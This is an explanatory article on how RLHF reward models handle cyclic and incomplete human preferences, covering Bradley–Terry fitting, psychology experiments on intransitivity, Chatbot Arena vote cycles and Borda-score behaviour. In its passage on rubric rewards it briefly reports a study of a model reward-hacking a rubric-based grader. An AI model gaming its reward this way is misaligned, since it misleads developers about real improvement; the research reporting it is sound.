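# Cyclic and incomplete human preferences in learning reward models from pairwise comparisons

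## What does a reward model assume about the people who compare responses?

A reward model is a trained function that gives each output of an AI system a single number. If the training works, outputs that people prefer get higher numbers. Developers fit the model to judgements in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. They then train a language model to produce answers that earn high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) recount in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that ChatGPT and Claude depended heavily on it.

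Numbers can always be ranked, but human preferences cannot always be. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case the preferences are cyclic. Or someone may find two answers so different in kind that neither seems at least as good as the other, in which case the preferences are incomplete. Philosophers and economists argued about such preferences long before anybody trained a language model on them, and their arguments are relevant to RLHF because a single score cannot represent either kind. The usual method also assumes a good deal more, as its steps show.

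### From comparisons to a trained model

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. Next they sample pairs of the model's responses to a given prompt, have people choose between them, and fit the reward model to the choices. Finally they train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses.

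People often compare responses to prompts that have no correct answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. The choices also come from many people. Lambert and colleagues describe one reward model fitted to the pooled choices of paid workers.

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 (he called the scores "playing strengths") and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For a fixed prompt and any two responses x and y, with rewards r(x) and r(y), the model sets

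P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that a person picks x, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Fitting then means choosing r so that the observed choices become as probable as possible, or equivalently so that the following loss is as small as possible:

Loss(r) = − average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

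with the average running over all the comparisons. If the reward model puts the chosen response two points ahead, the pair adds about 0.13 to the total before averaging. If it puts the chosen response two points behind, the pair adds about 2.13. The pressure thus falls mainly on pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

In the last stage the policy π changes so as to maximise

average of r(y) over responses y drawn from π − β · KL(π, π₀).

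Here π₀ is the policy after the demonstrations, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it: it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that π produces. The constant β sets the price of moving. Raheja and Pochhi give the reasons for the penalty (it discourages the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model, and it keeps responses varied) along with the exact solution:

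π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, a response that leads another by one point gains on it by a factor of e², about 7.4, relative to the starting odds. So the sizes of the reward differences matter to the finished model, and not merely their order. Without the penalty, the best policy gives the top-scoring response every time.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still makes the same assumption. Raheja and Pochhi show that its loss has the same form as the one above, with β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) in place of the reward.

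In 2026 a reward model fitted to comparisons is one source of reward among several. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers reward the model for passing the check, and *PaperGym* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to post-training for reasoning. For open-ended tasks, researchers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses a response on each criterion, and the assessments are combined into one number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models and had the model itself grade responses to hard-to-check tasks, using rubrics and a small set of human annotations. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites that report and others as signs that such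 rewards matter in large-scale training, but it still calls preference-based reward models broadly applicable, since checkable rewards require outcomes that can be checked. Developers still use preferences when there is no right answer, according to Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Rubrics have not removed the difficulty of judging responses to such tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which AI judges with the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model before training. A rubric total is also one number per response, so it has the same limits as any single score.

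### What a single score can represent

A person's preferences can be described without probabilities, using a betterness relation that holds between responses x and y when the person considers x at least as good as y. The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the other notions from this relation. A response x is strictly better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. The relation is complete if, for any two responses, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z.

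A score r represents the relation if r(x) ≥ r(y) holds exactly when x is at least as good as y. On a finite set of responses, such a score exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. If a score exists, the relation has both properties because the ordering of numbers does. Conversely, if the relation is complete and transitive, we can define r(x) as the number of responses that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every response that y is at least as good as, so r(x) ≥ r(y). If x is not at least as good as y, then by completeness y is strictly better. In that case r(y) > r(x), because y's count includes every response in x's count and also y itself, which x's count does not include.

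For a cycle the impossibility takes two lines:

If response A is strictly better than B, and B is strictly better than C, then their rewards satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so r(A) > r(C). If C is also strictly better than A, then r(C) > r(A), which contradicts r(A) > r(C).

If a person's preferences are incomplete but transitive, it is still possible to give every strictly better response a higher score. But any two scores are either equal or unequal, so each pair of responses the person can't compare becomes a tie or a ranking, and the scores don't show which pairs these were.

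RLHF needs more than an ordering of responses, because training maximises the average reward over a distribution of responses. The classic justification for maximising an average is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person's preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence, then a single utility function represents them, and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Lambert says that RLHF relies on this result but that essentially none of its conditions hold for preference data, because preferences drift while people label, depend on framing, and can be intransitive on complex material. He gives no counts of how often these problems occur, and their extent is an empirical question.

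The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding ten points to every reward therefore changes nothing. More importantly, r(A) − r(C) is the sum of r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C), so the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C.

Suppose people compare three responses to one prompt, choosing A over B in 90% of comparisons (odds of 9 to 1) and B over C in 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over C must be the product, 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. If people instead chose A over C in 70% of comparisons, the majority choices would still rank the responses A, B, C and meet the ordinal requirement, but the Bradley–Terry model could not fit all three percentages.

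Now suppose instead that people choose C over A in 70% of comparisons. Their preferences then form a cycle, because A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 70%. No set of scores can match the majority choice in all three pairs. *CurmElo* (Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis, 2021), which presents a method for ranking things from forced choices, lists graded versions of transitivity for probabilistic choices. The least demanding, weak stochastic transitivity, requires only that if people choose x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the rate for x over z to be at least as large as the larger of the other two rates. The Bradley–Terry model entails the strong version, so under that model A would have to beat C in at least 90% of comparisons. A actually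 beats C in 30%, which violates even the weak version.

Fang and colleagues attribute the limitation to the number of free quantities. Among n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, each of which could in principle take any value, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 independent reward differences to reproduce them. Three responses have three win rates and two independent differences, while ten responses have 45 and nine. Having fewer quantities to estimate lets the model rank responses from few data when its assumption is roughly right. When the assumption is wrong, the fit still returns rewards, but they only approximate win rates that no set of rewards can match exactly.

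### What can lie behind a cycle or a gap

A cycle in the data, or a pair without a clear verdict, can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another.

People make random errors when they compare options. A man who likes apples better than pears will sometimes tick "pears" because he misread the question. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such errors, since its logistic curve gives the worse option some chance of winning. Repeating the question averages the errors out, which is why Sankaran and colleagues count a person as holding x to be at least as good as y when he chooses x at least half the time. With only one answer per pair, chance alone can produce what looks like a cyclic preference. If someone judges each pair among three options once, and every judgment is a toss-up, the answers form a cycle one time in four.

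Other cycles persist however often the comparisons are repeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by George Schumm about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other colours seem equally attractive. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Her choice depends on a different colour in each comparison, and none of the choices is a mistake. The same pattern could arise with responses that differ in accuracy, tone and length.

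A group's preferences can be cyclic even when no member's preferences are. For example, three flatmates are choosing dinner. Ana ranks curry first, then pizza, then sushi; Ben ranks pizza, sushi, curry; Cleo ranks sushi, curry, pizza. Two of the three prefer curry to pizza, two prefer pizza to sushi, and two prefer sushi to curry. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise in the data used to fit a reward model whenever that data pools choices from different people.

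The cycle in the three-response example cannot come entirely from combining consistent individual rankings, as the flatmates' cycle does. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If the same pool of people judges every pair and all of them have consistent rankings, the three percentages can therefore sum to at most 200. The flatmates reach this limit, with two thirds agreeing on each pair. The percentages in the example sum to 220, and random slips cannot raise the average total above 200, so at least a fifth of this pool must hold the cyclic preference themselves.

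A person who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. A shopper who faces two cartons of the same milk with the same date is indifferent, because the cartons are equally good. Scores can represent indifference as two equal numbers, but they cannot represent incomparability. The encyclopedia's example of incomparability is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A small improvement to one option helps to tell the two conditions apart. Ten pence off one carton settles the shopper's choice, but sparing one minor tomb along with the pyramids would be unlikely to settle the other. In some other cases, a person who cannot compare two options at first can do so after learning or thinking more.

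Most pairs in a large dataset are never compared, because comparing every pair costs too much. A missing comparison is not evidence that two items are equal or that they are incomparable. Today's tennis champion, for example, never played one who retired before she was born. Fang and colleagues explain that a global ranking requires at least that the comparisons link all the items into one connected network. The model then infers the missing comparisons. In the three-response example, a developer who had collected only A against B and B against C would have inferred that A beats C in 93% of comparisons, but people choose A in 30%.

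Most of these distinctions are lost before the data reach a reward model. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has "about the same" in the middle, with the eight-point scale of the early Claude work, which has no midpoint and forces the rater to favor one response. Whatever the scale, he says, almost everyone reduces the answer to a chosen and a rejected response before applying the Bradley–Terry loss. Indifference between two cartons of milk, a guess about the panda and a firm preference for apples are then all recorded as one winner and one loser. Asking the same question repeatedly would reveal raters' slips, and recording who judged which pair would distinguish a Condorcet cycle from a cycle in one person's preferences. To distinguish a tie from a pair the rater can't compare, the form would have to offer "equally good" and "cannot compare" as separate answers.

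## How often are human comparisons cyclic?

Psychologists and economists have looked for cyclic preferences since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between small gambles. They agree that people's choices are sometimes cyclic, but dispute how many cycles remain after allowing for slips and changes of mind. Their estimates differ widely because they disagree about what would count as evidence. The same dispute applies to votes on language models, which are also harder to interpret because they mostly compare models, whereas a reward model has to score single responses.

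### Tversky's gambles

In the simplest kind of study, each respondent judges every pair once and the researcher counts the cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), list about a dozen such studies, the oldest of which Kenneth May published in 1954. They object that the number of cycles does not measure how far people are from a consistent ranking. Suppose someone ranks 102 options consistently but judges one pair the wrong way round. This mistake creates one cycle if the two options are two places apart in the ranking, but 100 if they are the best and the worst, one for each option in between. With only one answer per pair, the researcher also cannot tell whether an answer reflects a mistake or a preference.

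In 1969, Amos Tversky ran the most influential experiment in the field. He used five gambles, in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. Eighteen people volunteered, and he kept eight who seemed prone to cycles in a screening task. Each participant chose from each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. The table gives the prizes in the 2007 dollars that Regenwetter and colleagues used when they repeated the experiment.

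| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |

Tversky expected cycles because he thought some people follow a shortcut called a lexicographic semiorder. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) explain it with these gambles in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*. The person first compares the chances of winning and picks the gamble with the better chance if the difference exceeds some threshold. Otherwise they pick the one with the bigger prize. If the threshold is 3/24, the person goes by the prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, which differ by only 1/24, and so chooses a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But a and e differ by 4/24, so the person goes by the chance of winning and chooses e over a. With a threshold of 2/24, a cycle appears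 among four neighbouring gambles, and with 1/24, among three. If the person also errs a fifth of the time, they choose a over b in 80% of trials and a over e in only 20%.

This rule can apply to choices other than gambles. A rater might pick the better written of two responses unless the other is clearly more accurate. If each response in a long enough series is slightly more accurate and slightly clumsier than the one before, that rater would prefer each response to the next but the last to the first.

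People can also have cyclic preferences when they consider all the information. In another of Tversky's models, a person takes the difference between two options on every attribute, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, such choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if each difference counts in proportion to its size. If a difference twice as large counts for more than twice as much, a person can accept each of a series of small sacrifices but prefer the original option to the final one, which completes a cycle.

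Tversky tested for cyclic preferences by counting a participant as preferring x to y if they chose x in most of the 20 trials. This tests weak stochastic transitivity, and several of the eight participants failed. But when Iverson and Falmagne redid the statistics in 1985, only one of the violations was larger than chance could explain. Their correction had little effect. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne.

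### People who change their minds

Regenwetter and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if every one of Tversky's violations were statistically secure. They tell of a student, Jim, who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two places to meet. Out of 30 offers for each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. By Tversky's standard her preferences are cyclic. In fact she always picks whichever place is closer to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different rooms:

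- On Mondays her order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop.
- On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre.
- On Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library.

Her ranking is transitive on each day. But each preference in the cycle holds on two of the three days, so her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition, the triangle inequality. For any three options,

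P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This inequality is the earlier rule that the three percentages around a circle can sum to at most 200, with P(z over x) rewritten as 1 − P(x over z). Here it applies to one person who may hold a different transitive ranking on each occasion. For Jim's advisor, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so her choices satisfy the inequality.

Another advisor in the story chooses A over B in 90% of cases, B over C in 90%, and A over C in 70%. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, since the majority choices give the order A, B, C. But they violate the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. The three-response example also violates it, with 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.2.

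By this test, there is little evidence of cyclic preferences. Tversky had selected his eight participants for their tendency to produce cycles. Six of them had choice rates outside the permitted range, but only one was outside it by more than chance would explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated his experiment with 18 unscreened students. They added a set of gambles with equal expected winnings, which should be harder to choose between, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student again judged every pair 20 times. Out of 54 tests, one for each student and set of gambles, two showed a significant violation, and both came from the same student. When the researchers simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that break the inequality, the test detected 76.6% of them.

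They also criticise forcing people to choose, which is common when collecting preference data for language models too. If someone is indifferent among three gambles, chance decides which gamble in each pair they choose more often, even over many trials, and these majority choices often form a cycle.

Not everyone accepts the change of test. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung and colleagues supported Tversky's conclusion, though Regenwetter and colleagues reply that it left mixtures of rankings out of the comparison. Ranyard and colleagues kept weak stochastic transitivity as their criterion and fitted a simplified version of Tversky's adding-up model to his data and six replications. They found that it described most participants well, including many who violated the criterion in the way the model predicts. This supports the view that people compare gambles attribute by attribute, but it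 doesn't answer the objection about Jim's advisor, because the model can fit someone's average choices well whether or not their preferences were cyclic on any one occasion.

### What averages conceal

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), the psychologist Michael Birnbaum applies the same objection to the triangle inequality. He agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but argues that overall choice rates can't show whether preferences are transitive. He imagines people who compare three options over 100 rounds, judging every pair once per round. The table shows two of his cases.

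| Choices within one round | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 rounds | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 rounds | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 rounds | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 rounds |
| Reverse cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 rounds |
| Total choices of A over B | 66 | 66 |
| Total choices of B over C | 67 | 66 |
| Total choices of C over A | 67 | 66 |

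Person 1 is transitive in every round and Person 2 in none, yet their totals are nearly identical and both satisfy the triangle inequality. They differ only in the pattern within each round, and Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that shows that pattern.

Birnbaum also disputes the statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues used, which assumes that each of a person's choices is independent of the others. When he reanalyzed their data, he found that for 15 of the 18 students, choices were more similar in rounds close together in time than in rounds far apart. People seem to keep the same preferences for a while and then gradually change them, rather than pick a new ranking at every question.

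Birnbaum's own model assumes that a person's preferences, cyclic or not, stay fixed within a round, and that their answers contain random errors. To estimate the error rate, he asks people the same question twice in a round and counts how often their answers differ. If someone errs with probability e, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so answers that differ 18% of the time imply an error rate of 10%. Birnbaum and Gutierrez used this method in 2007 with 327 people choosing between versions of Tversky's gambles. They estimated that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences over the three gambles they analysed.

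That figure is the most direct estimate for individuals, but it concerns one set of gambles, and Birnbaum doesn't think the true number is zero. One of the 18 students in the 2011 experiment made the same circular choices among four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. If the student's rankings were transitive and the choices independent, the probability of so many would be about 0.008. Birnbaum concedes that it may still be chance, because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five. He suspects that small but real violations of transitivity occur when two probabilities look the same on the pie charts, so people treat them as equal.

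However, he rejects Tversky's explanation. In one test, 95% of people preferred a 5% chance of $4.25 (otherwise $3.25) to a 5% chance of $7.25 (otherwise $1.25). When the 5% became 95% in both gambles, only 7% preferred the gamble with the smaller top prize. This change should make no difference to someone who follows a lexicographic semiorder, because they compare one attribute at a time and the probability is the same for both gambles in each question.

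### The evidence from response times

The strongest claim on the other side comes from *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), a working paper from Lancaster University. It starts from the well-established findings that people choose both more reliably and faster when one option is clearly better for them. Slow choices therefore tend to be the close ones, in which random error can most easily change the outcome. If errors caused most cycles, nearly every cycle should contain at least one slow choice.

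The study used two existing data sets of repeated choices between lotteries, and counted a choice as fast if the person's average response time for that pair was below their own median. In the first data set, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in an average of 19.5 of 95 possible cycles, and every choice was fast in 54% of these violations. In the second, the average was 47.2 of 306, and every choice was fast in 90% of the violations. Violations made up only of fast choices thus occurred in 11% and 14% of possible cycles, respectively.

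By itself this count doesn't exclude people who switch between rankings. Jim's advisor could answer instantly every time and her choices would still form a circle. The paper's main method is meant to deal with such cases. It supposes that a person chooses x over y when

v(x, y) + noise > 0,

where v measures how strongly they prefer x to y. If the person has a transitive ranking with a utility u for each option, then v(x, y) is just u(x) − u(y), but the method allows v to take any value for each pair. It then uses choice frequencies and response times together to work out the sign of v in cases where the data imply the same sign whatever the distribution of the noise. A violation counts only if all the signs around a cycle are settled in this way. The authors find a substantial share of such violations in both data sets and say that no model with transitive preferences can explain them, including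 models in which a person's ranking varies from one occasion to the next. They call this "conclusive evidence" that non-transitive preferences exist.

The most common violations of transitivity resemble those Tversky described. People repeatedly give up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much worse chance for a lot more money, which returns them to the gamble they started with.

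If the link between speed and strength of preference holds for these choices, the study shows that cyclic preferences exist, but it is much weaker evidence of how common they are. Both data sets consist of lottery choices, and one comes from a replication of Tversky's task, so the rates of 11% and 14% describe the kind of options that researchers picked in order to find cycles. These rates are also shares of possible cycles, while Birnbaum's 1% is a share of people, so the figures don't directly conflict.

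### Groups

Mathematically, a person who switches between three rankings is the same as three people who each stick to one. Ana, Ben and Cleo, the flatmates who could not agree on dinner, have the same three rankings as Jim's advisor on her three teaching days, so the majority preferences are cyclic in both cases.

The cycle doesn't require such an even split. Suppose 100 raters compare three responses to a prompt. Forty rank them A, B, C; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B. Then 65 raters prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. With only these three rankings, the majority preference is cyclic whenever no ranking is held by half or more of the raters. Other rankings can remove the cycle. If 30 more raters join and all rank the responses A, C, B, then 70 out of 130 prefer A to C, and A beats both of the others.

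Regenwetter and colleagues examined 107 sets of pooled choices from earlier studies, including May's. In 12 of them, the choice rates did not fit any mixture of transitive rankings, but the discrepancy was statistically significant in only four, about as many as chance alone would produce. A pool can pass this test and still have a cyclic majority, as the 100 raters do. The result suggests that few people in these pools had cyclic preferences themselves, or at least too few to detect.

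Even that much is uncertain, because the test assumes that choices are independent. Birnbaum points out that people differ, and someone who takes the safer gamble once will probably take it again when the question is repeated. In the data from the 327 participants, the assumption failed badly for every pair of gambles.

### Votes on language models

The largest collections of human comparisons of AI output come from Chatbot Arena, a public platform where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. Pooling the votes gives a win rate for each pair of models, and these win rates can be cyclic.

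In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) checked seven tables of win rates, five from Arena and two from a TigerLab collection, and found that weak stochastic transitivity failed in four.

| Task | Source of votes | Weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Arena, recent models | Holds |
| Search | Arena | Holds |
| Questions about images | Arena | Fails |
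| Text to image | Arena | Fails |
| Text | Arena, older models | Fails |
| Text to video | TigerLab | Fails |
| Text to image | TigerLab | Holds |

In the votes on questions about images, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. All seven tables still had a Condorcet winner, a model that wins more than half its votes against every other model, so the cycles occurred only among models below first place.

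Gharat and colleagues conclude that violations of transitivity are "quite common", but they did not test whether chance could explain the win rates they observed. In the cycle among Arena's text-to-image models, the win rates are 52%, 52% and 51%. Distinguishing 51% from an even split at the usual confidence level takes roughly 9,600 votes on a single pair. For the older text votes and the two TigerLab tables, they required only that each pair of models had at least one comparison, so a cycle in those tables may come from a few votes.

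The reverse inference is just as risky, because a test that finds no significant cycle may simply have had too few votes. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, offers a way to obtain positive evidence for transitivity. Older tests presume that it holds and look for evidence against it. His test presumes that it fails and asks whether the data rule this out. The test compares how probable the votes are under the best-fitting win rates of any kind with how probable they are under the best-fitting win rates that violate weak stochastic transitivity:

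T = 2 · log(highest likelihood overall / highest likelihood with a violation).

If T exceeds 4.23, one can accept transitivity with a 5% risk of error. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of 100 votes. The nearest win rates that violate transitivity keep the first two at 60% and change the third to 50%. That gives T ≈ 4.03, and exceeding 4.23 would take about 106 votes per pair. If the win rates were 52%, it would take about 2,600 votes per pair. In the three-response example, the observed win rates already violate transitivity, so T is zero however many votes there are.

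Toyoda proves that the risk of wrongly accepting transitivity has the same upper limit for three items as for any larger number, and his simulations agree with the theory. He has not applied the test to human votes. The test requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which Arena data do not provide, and he leaves uneven or incomplete data to future work.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a more informative study of Arena, examines whether allowing for cycles helps predict votes. It used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, to test the Bradley–Terry rule that odds multiply along a chain. This rule follows from an axiom of choice that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The study found that the rule fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beats the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their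 results against other models imply 60.3%.

To measure the failure, they multiplied the difference between two models' scores by a factor k:

log-odds of i over j = k · (score of i − score of j).

For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. It was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A plausible reason is that near-copies share most of their qualities, so voters judge them on the few points where they differ.

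This departure from the Bradley–Terry model creates no cycles. Since k is positive, the model with the higher score is always more likely to win, so the majority choices follow the order of the scores. Many of a leaderboard's predicted win rates can therefore be wrong even when the majority preferences are transitive.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried models that allow cycles, by giving each language model several numbers instead of one. They judged each by its log loss, the average of −log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, on votes left out of its training data. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model, extended to handle ties, had a loss of about 1.05 per vote. The more flexible models reduced this by at most 0.0002 overall and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of language models missing from their training data. A correction for family relationships, with six extra parameters,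 reduced the loss by about 0.001, mostly because it predicted ties better.

If strong cycles were widespread among Arena's models, a method that can represent them should have predicted new votes noticeably better. The result is evidence against cycles being a major feature of the leaderboard, and it is consistent with the very slight majorities in the text-to-image cycle. It does not rule out weak cycles, or a few strong ones among rarely compared models, because these would hardly affect an average over all votes.

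### Responses to one prompt

Arena's win rates are averages over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores a response to a particular prompt. Averaging can both create cycles and hide them, so we can't infer much from any of this about the cycles that matter for a reward model.

Suppose Arena's prompts are one third coding problems, one third letters and one third recipes. Everyone ranks the models A, B, C on code, B, C, A on letters, and C, A, B on recipes. Across all prompts, A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of votes, so the overall results contain a cycle. But preferences on each individual prompt have no cycle, so a reward model could give the responses scores that match everyone's preferences.

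Averaging over prompts can also hide cycles. If half the prompts have the percentages from the three-response example and the other half have the reverse, every pair of models averages 50%. The leaderboard then shows three equal models, although no reward model can represent the majority preferences on any of the prompts.

We can't tell from Arena's votes which of these situations is closer to the truth. Bakshi and colleagues note that each prompt gets only one judgement, so people vote on one pair of responses rather than the three pairs a cycle requires. They say that their results for models need not carry over to reward models.

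Other human data come a little closer. In a data set called PRISM, 1,396 people each saw two to four responses on one screen. But they rated the responses, and one person's ratings cannot form a cycle because numbers have a fixed order. Bakshi and colleagues also looked at human comparisons of summaries, where k was 1.17 for two summaries by the same model. The effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone, and a factor like k does not measure cycles anyway. To measure cycles among three responses to one prompt, researchers would need people to judge all three pairs several times each, with a record of who made each judgment.

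AI judges can supply complete comparisons cheaply, and they provide some evidence on what averaging does. Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge responses by eight others to 200 prompts, sometimes two at a time and sometimes three, to test whether the odds between two responses depend on the third option, which Luce's axiom rules out. Pooled over prompts, a response's log-odds against its rival were 0.10 lower (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) when the third option was a near-copy of that response than when it was unrelated. Within single prompts the average shift was only 0.03, with an interval that includes zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. A 2026 test of AI judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, found that only 0.8 to 4.1% of triples violated transitivity, yet 33 to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle among their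 summaries. Both figures can hold because a few summaries make many triples. Eight summaries make 56, and if each triple had an independent 1% chance of being cyclic, 43% of documents would contain a cycle. These rates describe the AI judges' consistency, and people comparing the same summaries might be more or less consistent.

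## What does a single reward learn from cyclic comparisons?

There are few data on cycles among responses to a single prompt, but we can work out exactly how a reward model scores the responses in one. The Bradley–Terry fit still gives each response a single score, which depends on how many comparisons the response won, not on which responses it beat.

### Matching total wins

Suppose people compare responses i and j a total of n(i, j) times and choose i in a share p(i, j) of them. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is then

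Loss(r) = − sum over pairs of n(i, j) · [p(i, j) · log σ(r(i) − r(j)) + (1 − p(i, j)) · log σ(r(j) − r(i))].

At the best-fitting rewards, a slight change to any one reward leaves the loss where it is. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, therefore look for the point where the slope is zero. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so the loss changes with r(i) at the rate

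− sum over j of n(i, j) · [p(i, j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))].

Setting this to zero gives the first-order condition:

sum over j of n(i, j) · p(i, j) = sum over j of n(i, j) · σ(r(i) − r(j)).

The left side is the number of comparisons that response i won. The right side is the number the fitted model predicts it would win. The best fit matches every response's total wins, but it can be wrong about every pair.

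If people compare all pairs equally often, the equality of predicted and observed win totals also fixes the ranking. Suppose the fit gives x a higher reward than y. It then predicts that x beats y more than half the time and does better than y against every other response. So x has more predicted wins than y, and since predicted and observed totals are equal, x must have won more comparisons. Voting theorists call a response's average win rate its Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry rewards always rank responses by Borda score under these conditions, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any number.

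In the three-response example, A wins 90% of its comparisons with B and 30% of those with C, an average of 60%. C averages 55% (70% against A and 40% against B), and B averages 35% (10% against A and 60% against C). The fit therefore ranks A first, C second and B last. If A's reward is set to 0, C's is −0.14 and B's is −0.69.

| Comparison | People's choices | Prediction of the fit |
|---|---|---|
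| A over B | 90% | 67% |
| B over C | 60% | 37% |
| C over A | 70% | 47% |

The fit ranks A above C and C above B, which reverses two of the three majorities. No ranking can match all three, but the order C, A, B would reverse only the narrowest majority, the 60% who choose B over C. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss need not produce that order, because the loss doesn't measure how many majorities are reversed.

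Each prediction in the table is 23 points too low. If the fit underrates A against B, it must overrate A against C by the same amount to keep A's total right, and the same holds for B and C. With three responses and equal sampling, the errors are always the same size on every pair and go in the same direction around the cycle.

Suppose a policy starts by giving each response a third of the time and is then trained on these rewards with a weak penalty, β = 0.1. By the formula for the optimal policy, the ratio of A's probability to C's grows by a factor of about 4, and the ratio of A's to B's by nearly 1,000. The trained policy gives A about 80% of the time, C about 20%, and B less than 0.1%. Yet people choose C over A in 70% of comparisons, and in 66% they would choose a model that always answered with C over the trained policy. With a stronger penalty, β = 1, the policy would give A 42% of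 the time, C 37%, and B 21%.

People would still prefer the policy trained with β = 0.1 to its starting policy in 56% of comparisons. A Borda score measures how well a response does against an average opponent, so a policy trained to maximize it improves on average but can lose badly to one particular response.

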